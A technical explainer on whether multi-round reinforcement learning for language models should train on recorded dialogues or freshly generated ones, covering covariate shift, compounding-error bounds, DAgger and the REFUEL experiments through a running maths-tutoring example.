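# Recorded versus freshly generated training data for reinforcement learning from multi-round interaction

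## Multi-round training data and who writes each part of it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it act, scoring the result and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In multi-round interaction, the model acts several times before anyone can judge the result. It answers a user, calls a software tool or talks to another model, reads what comes back, and responds again. The training conversations can come from an existing log, or the model can generate them during training. Many training runs mix the two, taking some parts of each conversation from a log and generating the rest. Logs are cheaper, but the trained model will later have to continue conversations that it began itself, and these may differ from the logged ones.

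A student is asked how far a runner goes in four weeks if she runs 5 kilometres twice a week, and answers 20. In the recorded conversation, a human tutor first asks how often she runs each week, and the student notices the word "twice". The tutor then asks how far she runs in one week, and the student says 10. In the third round, the tutor suggests moving on to four weeks, and the student gets 40. If a developer trains a model on the tutor's third response, the model continues a conversation in which the human has already tutored competently for two rounds.

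Now suppose the model does the tutoring from the start. In the first round it wrongly tells the student to check the number of weeks, and the student answers that the problem does say four. In the second round the model just gives the answer, 40, and the student agrees. By the third round the student has the right number but no idea where it came from. No tutor in the log faced that situation, so the log has no example of how to recover from it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tutoring case to illustrate the mismatch, which can grow from round to round.

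Researchers have trained tutoring models with both recorded and freshly generated dialogues. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) uses MathDial, a collection of recorded dialogues in which crowd workers played the tutor and GPT-3.5 played the student. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its own tutoring dialogues with a simulated student.

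### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs a state, an action and a reward, and a transcript can supply the first two. In the notation of Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, the user opens with a message x₁, the model responds with y₁, the user replies with x₂, and so on for H rounds. A round is one response by the model and the reply it receives; most papers say "turn", and some of them count every utterance as a turn. The history before the model's response in round h is everything so far:

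s_h = (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_h)

This history is the state, and the response y_h is the action. The policy, written π(y_h | s_h), is the model viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each possible response, given the history. The other side follows a rule of its own, T(x_{h+1} | s_h, y_h), which the model does not control. The probability of a whole conversation is then a product in which the two writers alternate:

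p(conversation) = p(x₁) · π(y₁ | s₁) · T(x₂ | s₁, y₁) · π(y₂ | s₂) · …

Training changes only the π factors. But s₂ contains y₁, so changing how the model first responds also changes how often each history occurs in every later round. A policy's history distribution is how often each history occurs under that policy. A log's history distribution is that of the data-collecting policy, meaning whichever person or model wrote the recorded responses.

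Treating the transcript as the state is a simplification, since two students can type the same words but understand different things. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the history as an observation of a partly hidden situation. It also treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action, whereas Gao and colleagues treat the whole response as one action.

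The reward often arrives only at the end of the interaction. In the experiments of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, a simulated student attempts the problem several times after the tutoring dialogue. The reward is the share of correct answers, minus a penalty if any judge model rejects the tutoring, for instance because the tutor gave away the solution. The whole dialogue gets one number, so the reward doesn't show which of the tutor's responses helped.

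The roll-in is the process that produces the history up to a given round, and a rollout lets a policy continue from there, usually to the end of the conversation. Going back to an earlier round is easy with text because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a developer can feed the same partial transcript to the model again and get a different continuation. A robot can't return to an earlier state this way after an irreversible action such as dropping a glass.

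### Policy-gradient and preference training

Policy-gradient methods work on what the model has just generated. The developer samples conversations, scores them, and shifts the model's parameters in the direction

average over conversations of Σ_h ∇ log π(y_h | s_h) · A_h

where A_h, the advantage, measures how much better the outcome was than some baseline. Responses that led to above-average outcomes become more likely and the others less so. The average runs over conversations that the current policy produces, which is why the method in its basic form calls for fresh data. A widely used variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and takes the group's mean reward as the baseline. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues sampled eight full dialogues per problem in this way and gave every tutor response in a dialogue the same advantage. The student's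 words stay in the history, but the model gets no training on producing them. *MIMESIS* (2026), a method for training agents against a learned user simulator (a model that writes the user's side), likewise leaves user messages and tool outputs out of the loss.

Preference training starts from pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the best-known form, DPO, which takes two responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

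−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|s)/π_ref(y⁺|s) − log π(y⁻|s)/π_ref(y⁻|s) ] )

π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the starting version of the model being trained, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Computing the loss doesn't require the model to generate anything during training, so the pairs can come from a file.

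### Offline, off-policy and single-round

Data are offline if the developer gathers them before training and does not refresh them, and online if some version of the model keeps interacting during training. Separately, data are on-policy if they come from the exact version of the model that the next update will change. Data from any other source, including older versions of the same model, are off-policy.

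Data can therefore be online and still off-policy. The classic example is the replay buffer, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes from both purely fresh and purely fixed data. Each new version of the policy adds its experience to a common store, and training draws on the entire store, so a tutor may learn from a dialogue it held fifty updates ago. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how out of date the generating model could become. They kept one copy of the model for generating responses and another for training, and copied the trained weights to the generating copy every s updates. At s = 1 every response comes from the newest weights, and if the weights are never copied the data are offline. At s = 10 new responses keep arriving, but nine updates in ten use responses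 from out-of-date weights.

Recorded data can also be on-policy, but only briefly. In the standard DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the starting model writes both responses, people label them, and the dataset does not change after that. The data are on-policy for the first update and off-policy from the second onwards.

Papers use the terms "online", "offline" and "on-policy" loosely. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that "online" and "offline" have no agreed definition for language models, and that some researchers call training offline whenever the reward model stays fixed, even if the responses are new. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort methods by who produced the text and warn that this division does not match the one between offline and online. Multi-round data adds another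 ambiguity, because a paper may call its data on-policy when the model wrote only the last response and an expert wrote the history before it. It is safer to label each part of a conversation separately.

The choice between a single-round and a multi-round objective is independent of whether the data is recorded or freshly generated. A single-round objective scores a response by its immediate quality or effect, and a multi-round objective scores it by how the rest of the conversation turns out. Scarlatos and colleagues use a single-round objective, rewarding tutor responses that follow good teaching practice and make the student's next reply likely to be correct. Snell and colleagues pursue long-run reward from a fixed data set by estimating how much reward usually follows each action. In one of Gao and colleagues' comparison methods, the current model generates the whole history with a simulated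 user, but only the last response is used for training.

### The parts that can come from storage

A multi-round training example has five parts: the opening prompt, the earlier rounds, the candidate responses, the other side's replies, and the scores. A developer can prepare each part in advance or generate it during training.

The opening prompt nearly always comes from storage, even in the most interactive set-ups. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, for example, drew theirs from 10,000 stored maths problems. Scarlatos and colleagues trained entirely on stored data. They took conversation histories from MathDial and collected candidate responses from the human tutor and three language models. Before training, they scored each candidate with a model that predicts whether the student will answer correctly and with GPT-4o, which applied a teaching rubric. They then trained with DPO on the resulting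 pairs.

User replies are harder to store, because a recorded reply answers a recorded response and may not fit what the model says in training. A developer can still use recorded replies despite this mismatch. In one of their two settings, Gao and colleagues took the user questions from existing dialogues and put them to the model in order, regardless of its answers. The model then has to build on its own earlier answers, but the user's questions don't respond to them.

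A newly generated response can still be scored from stored data. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor that reads a position and a student's recorded wrong move, then writes new guidance. A simulated student chooses a revised move, and the reward is looked up in a table that the chess engine Stockfish filled in beforehand. This works because the possible moves in a position are few enough to list, but no such table is available for tutoring in free text.

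A recorded response can also be used to score fresh ones. *PivotRL* (2026), from NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, takes expert transcripts of software agents, has the current model respond afresh at chosen points, and scores only that response. Its developers first rewarded word-for-word agreement with the expert. On τ²-Bench, a test of conversational tool use, the model scored 57.3, slightly worse than the 58.4 from plain imitation of the same data. They then accepted any action that does the same job as the expert's, and trained only at points, selected before training, where the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The score rose to 63.8. Imitation still did better on one of the four benchmarks, the coding test SWE-Bench Verified, by 37.4 to 32.7. NVIDIA adopted the method for its Nemotron-3-Super model.

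The common set-ups differ in how many of the five parts they take from storage.

| Set-up | Opening prompt | Earlier rounds | Response being trained | Reply to that response | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on logs | Stored | Stored | Stored | Not needed | Not needed | Imitation baseline in Scarlatos and colleagues |
| Preference training on the last round | Stored | Stored | Stored pair | Not needed, or predicted beforehand | Stored | DPO tutor in Scarlatos and colleagues |
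| Fresh response to a recorded history | Stored | Stored | Fresh | Only as far as scoring requires | Fresh | *PivotRL* |
| Full interaction | Stored | Fresh | Fresh | Fresh, often simulated | Fresh | Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues; *MIMESIS* |

### Why developers prepare data in advance

Live people are often unavailable for training. Levine and colleagues observe that practising on them may be prohibitively expensive at the scale conversational training needs. A business that already employs people to talk to customers, however, can record those conversations as they happen. In medicine, a half-trained policy would also be dangerous. Scarlatos and colleagues report that they did not have access to as many students as their method required. Simulated users avoid these problems, but a simulator is another model to build and run, and it may not behave like the people it stands for. Snell and colleagues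 see it as a main advantage of fixed data that it requires neither live interaction nor a simulator.

Speed is another reason to use recorded histories. In a live conversation, each response has to wait for the reply to the previous one, and a tool may take minutes to return. With recorded histories, every round of every conversation is available at once, so a developer can spread the generation of responses over as many machines as are free. Lanchantin and colleagues note that this becomes easier the less often the copy of the model generating responses has to be updated to match the one being trained.

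A team can also reuse stored data to train several models, or to repeat a run with a single setting changed, knowing that the data did not vary. Scarlatos and colleagues gave each candidate response one score for the student's likely success and another for teaching quality, and could change the weight of each score without generating new responses. Public preference data sets allow people who never ran the original model to reuse its responses too. However, if another model wrote the responses, the usual reference model no longer matches the data. Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it.

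### Cutting a conversation into single-round examples

Most preference-training software expects one prompt and two competing responses. The usual way to fit a conversation into that format is to treat everything before the last response as the prompt. A dialogue of H rounds then becomes one example, with H − 1 rounds of context and a single response to train. Gao and colleagues report that the original DPO work handled a well-known set of multi-round dialogues from Anthropic this way. Commercial services have also built in this restriction. According to the guide to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* service, which the company is now winding down, the two competing messages must be versions of the last assistant message, and training covers only that turn.

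A less wasteful version cuts the dialogue at every response, so a three-round dialogue yields three examples with histories of increasing length. Scarlatos and colleagues cut 483 training dialogues this way and compared several candidate responses at each cut, which gave them 9,662 preference pairs. *PivotRL* cuts its expert transcripts in the same way before choosing which points to keep.

The shortcut is convenient and may lose little when each answer is mostly independent of the others. In tutoring, it has two problems. First, if an example ends with the response, training cannot reward a hint for helping the student two rounds later unless someone estimates that later benefit separately. Second, cutting at every round trains every response, but the data-collecting policy still wrote each history. The histories in training therefore differ from those in use, which Gao and colleagues call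 covariate shift, a term from statistics. The tutor in the runner example could learn all three of the human's responses perfectly and still have no practice with a student it had confused.

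## Why small differences between models grow over a conversation

Covariate shift matters because it can grow larger than the difference between models that causes it. How large it can get is easiest to work out in imitation learning, where a developer trains a model to copy an expert's recorded responses. Suppose a tutoring model trained on a human tutor's dialogues responds wrongly in 2% of rounds when given histories the human produced. At that rate, it would make an average of 0.4 mistakes over 20 rounds. But this estimate holds only while the histories resemble the human's, and they may not after the model's first mistake.

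### How one mistake leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the possible cost of such mistakes grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as follows. Each round costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π over H rounds (the two papers write T for the number of rounds). The expert is π*, and ε is how often the model's response differs from the expert's, averaged over the histories that the expert produces. Then

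J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εH²

Errors can grow with the square of a conversation's length because one mistake can lead to many more. The chance that the first mistake falls in a given round is at most the model's error rate in that round. After that mistake, the model faces histories that were absent from its training, so its low error rate no longer applies, and in the worst case it does badly in every remaining round. A mistake in the first of 20 rounds, for example, can spoil all 20. In a conversation of H rounds, the first mistake can happen in any round, with an average chance of at most ε per round, and it can spoil up to H rounds, so the expected number of spoiled rounds is at most εH².

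Some tasks do reach quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In a simple case that fits their formula, there are two possible answers, and the right one is always to repeat the previous answer. When the model is shown the correct previous answer, it slips in 2% of rounds. On its own, it copies its own last answer, so a single slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip reverses it. The formula gives an expected 0.28 wrong answers in 5 rounds and 3.3 in 20. If each slip affected only its own round, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.4. A tutor that misreads "four weeks" as "five" and then relies on its own earlier figure repeats its error in much the same way.

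### Asking the expert about the learner's own histories

Both papers propose letting the learner influence which histories the expert responds to. The 2011 method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works in a loop:

1. The expert carries out the task, and the developer trains a first model to imitate the recorded responses.
2. The current model carries out the task, producing histories that contain its own mistakes.
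3. At each of these histories, the expert gives the response it would have made. The task still continues with the model's response, so the expert's answer serves only as a training example.
4. The developer adds the new examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new model on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.
5. After a set number of repetitions, the developer keeps the version that does best on validation data.

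In the runner example, the model has wrongly told the student to check the number of weeks, and the human tutor would now supply the response that helps the student.

A developer can also let the expert take some of the rounds in step 2, because a poor early model may reach histories that a better one never would. The expert's share must then shrink towards zero over the repetitions. Ross and colleagues report that letting the model take every round after the first repetition often works best in practice. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to software agents, with a stronger language model as the expert.

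Fresh histories alone do not guarantee linear growth. It also matters how much damage one wrong response can do. Let u be the most that a single wrong response can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that a model with an error rate of ε on its own histories satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uεH

The proof starts with the expert acting in every round, then replaces the expert with the model one round at a time. Each of the H replacements adds at most u times the chance that the model errs in that round. DAgger's guarantee has the same form, plus a constant, after a number of repetitions roughly proportional to uH. In that guarantee, ε is the error rate of the single policy that best fits all the histories collected during those repetitions.

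If u stays about the same as tasks get longer, the bound grows linearly with the number of rounds. A good tutor can usually repair a confusing hint within a round or two. With u = 2, an error rate of 2% and 20 rounds, the bound is 0.8 (leaving out DAgger's constant), whereas εH² is 8. But if the model has given away the answer, no later tutor can make the student forget it. Then u can be as large as the number of rounds, and the bound is quadratic again.

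The guarantee also requires the model to be capable of imitating the expert on the messier histories, or ε will be high there. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which large neural networks do not have. Finally, an expert has to be available to answer in the middle of the model's own conversations. Reinforcement learning avoids this last requirement by scoring the conversations instead of having an expert correct them, but it gets much less information from each one.

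### The bound for two policies in a dialogue

Wang and colleagues adapt the argument to dialogue. Their theorem has no expert and compares any two policies, such as the data-collecting policy π_data and the trained model π. The policy difference in round i is

ε_i = average over logged histories s of Σ_y |π(y|s) − π_data(y|s)|

where the sum runs over every possible response y. It is 0 if the policies behave identically on those histories and 2 if they never give the same response. The history mismatch Δ_i is the same kind of sum for the two history distributions, taken over every possible history at round i. In this notation the rounds run from 0 to H − 1.

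Both policies face the same opening prompts, so Δ_0 = 0. In any later round, a pair made up of a history and a response can differ between the policies for two reasons: the histories already differed, which contributes at most Δ_i, or the policies respond differently to the same history, which contributes at most ε_i. The other side then replies. It follows the same rule whichever model it is talking to, so its reply can't widen the gap. This gives

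Δ_{i+1} ≤ Δ_i + ε_i, and therefore Δ_i ≤ ε_0 + ε_1 + … + ε_{i−1}

The mismatch thus grows by at most the new policy difference each round. Suppose that the reward in each round lies between −R_max and R_max, and let J now stand for the expected total reward, or return. The expected reward in round i can differ by at most R_max(Δ_i + ε_i), and adding up the rounds gives

|J(π) − J(π_data)| ≤ R_max · Σ_{i=0}^{H−1} (H − i) ε_i

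Each policy difference counts once in its own round and once in every later round, so in a conversation of H rounds, a difference in the first response counts H times as much as one in the last.

If ε is 0.02 in every round, the sum is 0.3 for a conversation of 5 rounds and 4.2 for one of 20, so making the conversation four times as long makes the bound fourteen times as large. Any two policies can differ by at most 2R_max per round, which is 10R_max over 5 rounds and 40R_max over 20. The bound therefore rises from 3% of that maximum to a little over 10%.

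The chance of leaving the logged conversations grows much more slowly. A model that departs from the data in 2% of rounds has a 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 chance of never having departed after 5 rounds, and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 after 20. The chance of at least one departure therefore rises from about 10% to 33%, which is little more than a threefold increase. The rest of the growth in the bound comes from the extra rounds in which an early departure can do damage. (The two calculations use 0.02 in slightly different senses. Wang and colleagues' measure counts each shift in probability twice, once where it is lost and once where it is gained, so an ε of 0.02 corresponds to a departure in only 1% of rounds. The chances of never departing are then 0.95 and 0.82.)

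The quadratic growth also depends on having a reward in every round. If the reward comes only at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same proof uses only the mismatch in the final round, and the bound becomes R_max · Σ ε_i. This bound grows linearly, from 0.1R_max for 5 rounds to 0.4R_max for 20. When every round has a reward, a longer conversation also has more total reward to lose, so as a share of the reward at stake, the possible loss grows roughly in proportion to length in both cases.

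Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a simulated user whose replies differ from a real person's.

### A ceiling in both directions

Wang and colleagues prove that the gap is no larger than the sum, which is weaker than their conclusion that errors compound quadratically when training uses recorded histories. The gap can be smaller because a student may ignore an odd remark or ask a question that brings the tutor back to the point, and some differences don't affect the reward.

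The bound also limits the gap in either direction, so a policy that differs from the log by teaching better makes the sum as large as one that differs by teaching worse. This hardly matters in imitation, where the aim is to match the expert. In reinforcement learning, the aim is to do better than whoever wrote the log. The theorem implies that a large improvement requires a large policy difference somewhere, so a large sum is not evidence that training has gone wrong.

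When a developer trains a model on recorded histories, the model's average reward on those histories can differ from its average reward in use by at most R_max · Δ_i in round i. With a policy difference of 0.02 in every round, these bounds add up to 0.2R_max over 5 rounds and 3.8R_max over 20. The average reward on recorded histories may be higher or lower than the average in use.

A value of 0.02 is also very low for language models. The measure compares exact wording, so two tutors who always ask the same question in different words have the maximum difference of 2, even if the student learns the same from both. With differences that large, the sum exceeds the largest possible gap between two policies, so the bound provides no information. The bound is better for explaining how mismatch accumulates than for predicting a particular model's loss.

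Recorded dialogues cannot show a model's own mistakes accumulating, because people wrote the histories. *Replicating Complex Dialogue Policy of Humans via Offline Imitation Learning* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless uses them to support treating the quadratic bound as a description of what happens in dialogue, with the chance of a mistake growing quadratically with the number of rounds. It compares how well a model predicts the human's next action in the first and second halves of the dialogues. For an ordinary supervised model, accuracy fell from 0.21 to 0.17 on one data set, from 0.87 to 0.80 on another and from 0.92 to 0.89 on a third, and rose slightly on a fourth. The falls must have causes other than the model's earlier mistakes, perhaps that later actions are harder to predict or that the model saw only the most recent 512 tokens.

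Measuring drift requires histories that the model itself produced. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured drift this way in software agents and reported that covariate shift gets steadily worse over the course of a task.

### When errors do not compound

Errors don't build up over a conversation if the model can recover from them. The quantity u describes how well the expert recovers, but a deployed model has to recover by itself. A model that has learned only from smooth conversations may fail to recover even where a human tutor could do so easily.

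Enough training data may also keep errors contained. The bound εH² treats the error rate per round, ε, as fixed, but longer conversations contain more examples to learn from, which tends to lower it. Suppose the expert always responds the same way to the same history, and training chooses among M candidate policies, including the expert's. If a candidate has probability p of departing from the expert at least once in a conversation, its chance of matching the expert throughout n recorded conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. With a million candidates and 1,000 conversations, any candidate that matches all the data has a p below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. This limit does not depend on the number of rounds in each conversation.

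The expected loss is then at most p times the total reward at stake. If that total is fixed, this bound doesn't depend on the length of the conversation, and if every round carries its own reward, it grows linearly with length. Plain imitation of recorded data can therefore achieve the linear growth that once seemed to require a method like DAgger. Without further assumptions about the policies, asking the expert interactively can't improve on this guarantee in general. A similar result holds for experts whose responses vary, provided that training uses the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models, though the error then falls more slowly as data accumulate.

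For these results to hold, the model must be able to represent the expert's behaviour, and it should use the same parameters in every round, as language models do. If it had to learn a separate rule for each round, the number of candidate policies would grow with the length of the conversation. The results also cover only imitation, so they guarantee nothing for a developer who uses recorded histories to train a policy that deliberately departs from the log.

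A robotics experiment also suggests that the amount of data matters. Some robot policies plan several movements and carry them out before observing the scene again, which gives errors fewer chances to build up. If compounding errors were the main problem, a policy trained on data that better covered the situations a robot meets should work best when it observes the scene after every movement. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors significantly affected the best number of movements between observations only with the smallest data set, of 100 demonstrations. Further rounds of a DAgger-style method, in which a human corrects the robot, changed that number slightly or not at all. Robot control is very different from tutoring, but the result fits the idea that compounding weakens as the data grow.

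### Similar actions, different conversations

The theory leaves open how much conversations diverge when a model changes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on fresh multi-round interaction. They mainly used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. The tasks included writing programs with feedback from tests, calling software tools, querying databases and crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole.

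Training helped when the models had many rounds. It raised the smaller model's success rate on the programming tasks from 48.3% to 59.0% with eight rounds per task, but lowered it from 34.0% to 29.2% with two. If training had improved every response, short interactions should have benefited too.

Zhu and colleagues therefore gave both versions of the smaller model the same histories and compared their next actions. Half the histories came from the original model and half from the trained one, so that neither had the advantage of more familiar histories. Each version produced 16 actions per history. The researchers scored programs by the share of tests passed and grid moves by an exact calculation of the best result still achievable. The trained model did better on only 46.8% of the programming histories and 42.8% of the grid histories.

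The result reversed when the researchers made the previous action worse, either by having a small model damage the program or by moving the player away from the goal. The trained model chose the better action from these histories in 67.3% of programming cases and 65.7% of grid cases. It also finished the task more often than the original model, 38.5% versus 22.9% of the time for programming and 51.3% versus 38.6% on the grid. In a separate test on failed tool calls, the trained model's next action corrected the error 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original model.

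Evaluating a model only on recorded histories can be misleading. During training, Zhu and colleagues tracked the quality of single actions on a fixed set of 512 histories from the original model. On the programming tasks, this score fell by 0.097 while the reward for whole interactions rose by 0.331. A developer who watched only the fixed histories would have concluded that training was making the model worse. The fall may partly reflect the scoring, because a program that passes few tests can still produce feedback that helps in the next round. Varying the number of rounds allowed during training largely prevented the fall.

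The study also measured the probability each model assigned to the other's actions, this time on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers gave each action a surprise score, the negative logarithm of its probability under the original model, so less likely actions scored higher. The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the original model's own, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. Most of the trained model's actions in any one round were therefore ones the original model might plausibly have taken.

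Whole interactions had very different probabilities under the two models. The ratio of an interaction's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original is the product of the ratios for the model's individual responses. The environment's replies cancel out because the environment follows the same rule with both models. Even if each response were just twice as likely under the trained model, a 20-round interaction would be about a million times as likely. The natural logarithm of the ratio reached about 228 for the trained model's successful interactions, a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹, and was about 26 for the original model's.

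The two measurements are not fully comparable, because the scores for single actions leave out the model's written reasoning and the ratios for whole interactions include it. Some of the rise of 228 in the logarithm may therefore reflect a change in how the model reasons rather than in what it does. The change within each round is still large. The tasks allowed at most 50 rounds, so the logarithm must have risen by at least 4.6 per round on average, which makes a typical full response about 100 times as likely under the trained model. Length does not explain the result. When Zhu and colleagues paired interactions from the two models that differed in length by no more than 10%, the trained model's still had a logarithm 186 higher on Terminal-Bench and 806 higher on the tool-calling tasks.

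A log can therefore have good coverage of single actions but poor coverage of histories, where coverage is how much of what a good policy would encounter and do appears in the data. A log from the original model would include many actions like the trained model's, but hardly any of the sequences in which the trained model combines them. Zhu and colleagues did not train a model on such a log, so they did not measure how much this would reduce performance. However, the trained model's advantage was largest after mistakes, and a log of competent tutoring contains few of them.

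## Dialogue experiments that vary which rounds are recorded and which are fresh

To measure how much worse a model performs when trained on recorded histories, a researcher has to train the same starting model several times and change only the source of the data. Gao and colleagues came close to this in October 2024. Their experiment is small by current standards, since they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on conversations of at most five rounds. But they varied the source of the histories separately from the source of the responses, whereas most later comparisons have changed both at once.

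### How REFUEL works

In Gao and colleagues' own method, REFUEL, only the opening prompt comes from storage. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Take a stored prompt, and choose at random a conversation length H from one to five rounds and a round h within it.
2. Let the current model, π_t, hold a conversation of H rounds with a simulated user.
3. Go back to the history s_h, have the model write a second response y′_h, and let the conversation run to round H again.
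4. Score both complete conversations with an existing reward model, which gives r for the first and r′ for the second.
5. After doing this for every prompt, train the model on the resulting pairs.

Training minimises the average of

( (1/η) · [ log π(y_h|s_h)/π_t(y_h|s_h) − log π(y′_h|s_h)/π_t(y′_h|s_h) ] − [ r − r′ ] )²

The first bracket measures how far training has raised the probability of one response relative to the other. The loss is zero when this change equals η times the difference in final score. Suppose that in one continuation of the runner example, the tutor asks how often she runs, and the conversation scores 0.9. In the other, the tutor wrongly tells the student to check the number of weeks, and the conversation scores 0.4. With η = 2, the logarithm of the probability ratio should rise by 1, which makes the question about 2.7 times as likely relative to the wrong hint. DPO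 would use only which conversation scored higher, while REFUEL also uses the size of the difference.

The formula comes from looking for the policy that earns the most reward without moving far from π_t. Let Q(s, y) be the expected final score if the model gives response y to history s and π_t handles all the later rounds. The objective is the average of Q minus 1/η times the KL divergence from π_t, where KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The exact solution is

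π_{t+1}(y|s) = π_t(y|s) · exp(η Q(s, y)) / Z(s)

The normalising term Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(s, y) = (1/η) · [ log Z(s) + log π_{t+1}(y|s)/π_t(y|s) ]

Z depends on the history but not on the response, so subtracting the same equation for y′ removes Z if both responses follow the same history. This is why REFUEL goes back to an earlier round instead of comparing two unrelated conversations. Q is also unknown, but the final score of a single continuation equals Q on average, and a squared-error loss with a noisy target is smallest when the prediction equals the target's average. REFUEL therefore needs no extra network to estimate Q. The second continuation serves the same purpose as the baseline in policy-gradient training.

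Gao and colleagues prove that after T iterations at least one of the policies π_t comes close to any comparison policy π* that the training data cover:

J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ O( H·√(1/T) + H·√(C_s · C_y · ε) )

Here O(…) leaves out constant factors, and ε is the average squared error in fitting the differences in Q on the model's own histories. C_s is the largest ratio of a history's probability under π* to its probability under one of the policies π_t, and C_y is the same ratio for single responses. The coverage assumption is that both are finite.

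Fresh interaction does not guarantee coverage. If good tutoring begins by asking the student to draw the problem, and the current model never does this, its own conversations contain nothing about what happens next. Even when the constants are finite, they can be too large to be useful. Zhu and colleagues found that training had made whole interactions roughly 10⁹⁹ times as likely, and a comparison policy that far from π_t would put a similarly large number under the square root. The theorem also starts from a policy that picks responses uniformly at random, whereas the experiments start from a chat model.

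### Five ways to build the training data

The experiment compares REFUEL with four alternatives.

| Condition | History | Responses compared | Round trained | Conversation continues after the response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last round offline | Recorded | Recorded | Last | No |
| Last round mixed | Recorded | Fresh | Last | No |
| Last round online | Fresh | Fresh | Last | No |
| All rounds mixed | Recorded | Fresh | Any | Yes, to the end |
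| REFUEL | Fresh | Fresh | Any | Yes, to the end |

The recorded dialogues came from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks. Gao and colleagues ran the first four conditions with three training methods: DPO, a policy-gradient method called RLOO, and REBEL, their earlier method for single-round problems. REBEL is the closest match to REFUEL because both use the same squared-error loss. Each trained model then held five-round dialogues with the simulated user, starting from 500 unseen prompts. GPT-4 compared these dialogues with those of the original Llama 3, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

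| Win rate (%), REBEL-based conditions | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last round offline | 51.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Last round mixed | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last round online | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| All rounds mixed | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, one iteration | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
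| REFUEL, two iterations | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

The largest gain, 4.8 points, comes from replacing the recorded responses with the model's own while keeping the histories unchanged. Training on recorded responses (the offline condition) gave an average below 50%, meaning that GPT-4 preferred the untrained model. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the responses, because the offline condition also had more examples (205,000, against about 64,000 in the others), a larger share of one-round dialogues and a different value of η.

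The remaining four conditions cover every combination of recorded or fresh histories with last-round or any-round training. Fresh histories add 2.7 points when only the last round is trained and 2.5 when any round is. Training any round instead of only the last adds 2.7 points with recorded histories and 2.4 with fresh ones. The two changes therefore give similar gains, and the gain from one hardly depends on whether the other is made.

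Fresh histories also helped in last-round training with the other two methods, by 2.0 points with DPO and 3.7 with RLOO. But with RLOO, fresh responses to recorded histories did 2.1 points worse than recorded responses, and training any round from recorded histories (50.2%) beat training the last round from fresh ones (48.0%). These RLOO results contradict Gao and colleagues' statement that methods with fresh histories consistently outperformed those with recorded histories. With REBEL, the last-round-online and all-rounds-mixed conditions are practically tied.

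REFUEL did worse in the first round than its average suggests, trailing the last-round-mixed model by 55.2% to 60.0%. The history at that point is just the opening prompt, so no condition suffers from a mismatch. By the fifth round, REFUEL led by 58.6% to 48.4%. The training objectives may explain the first-round result. In the last-round-mixed condition, 54% of examples are one-round conversations, in which the score depends only on the first answer. REFUEL trains the first round in about 46% of its examples, but more than half of those come from longer conversations, in which the score also depends on later rounds.

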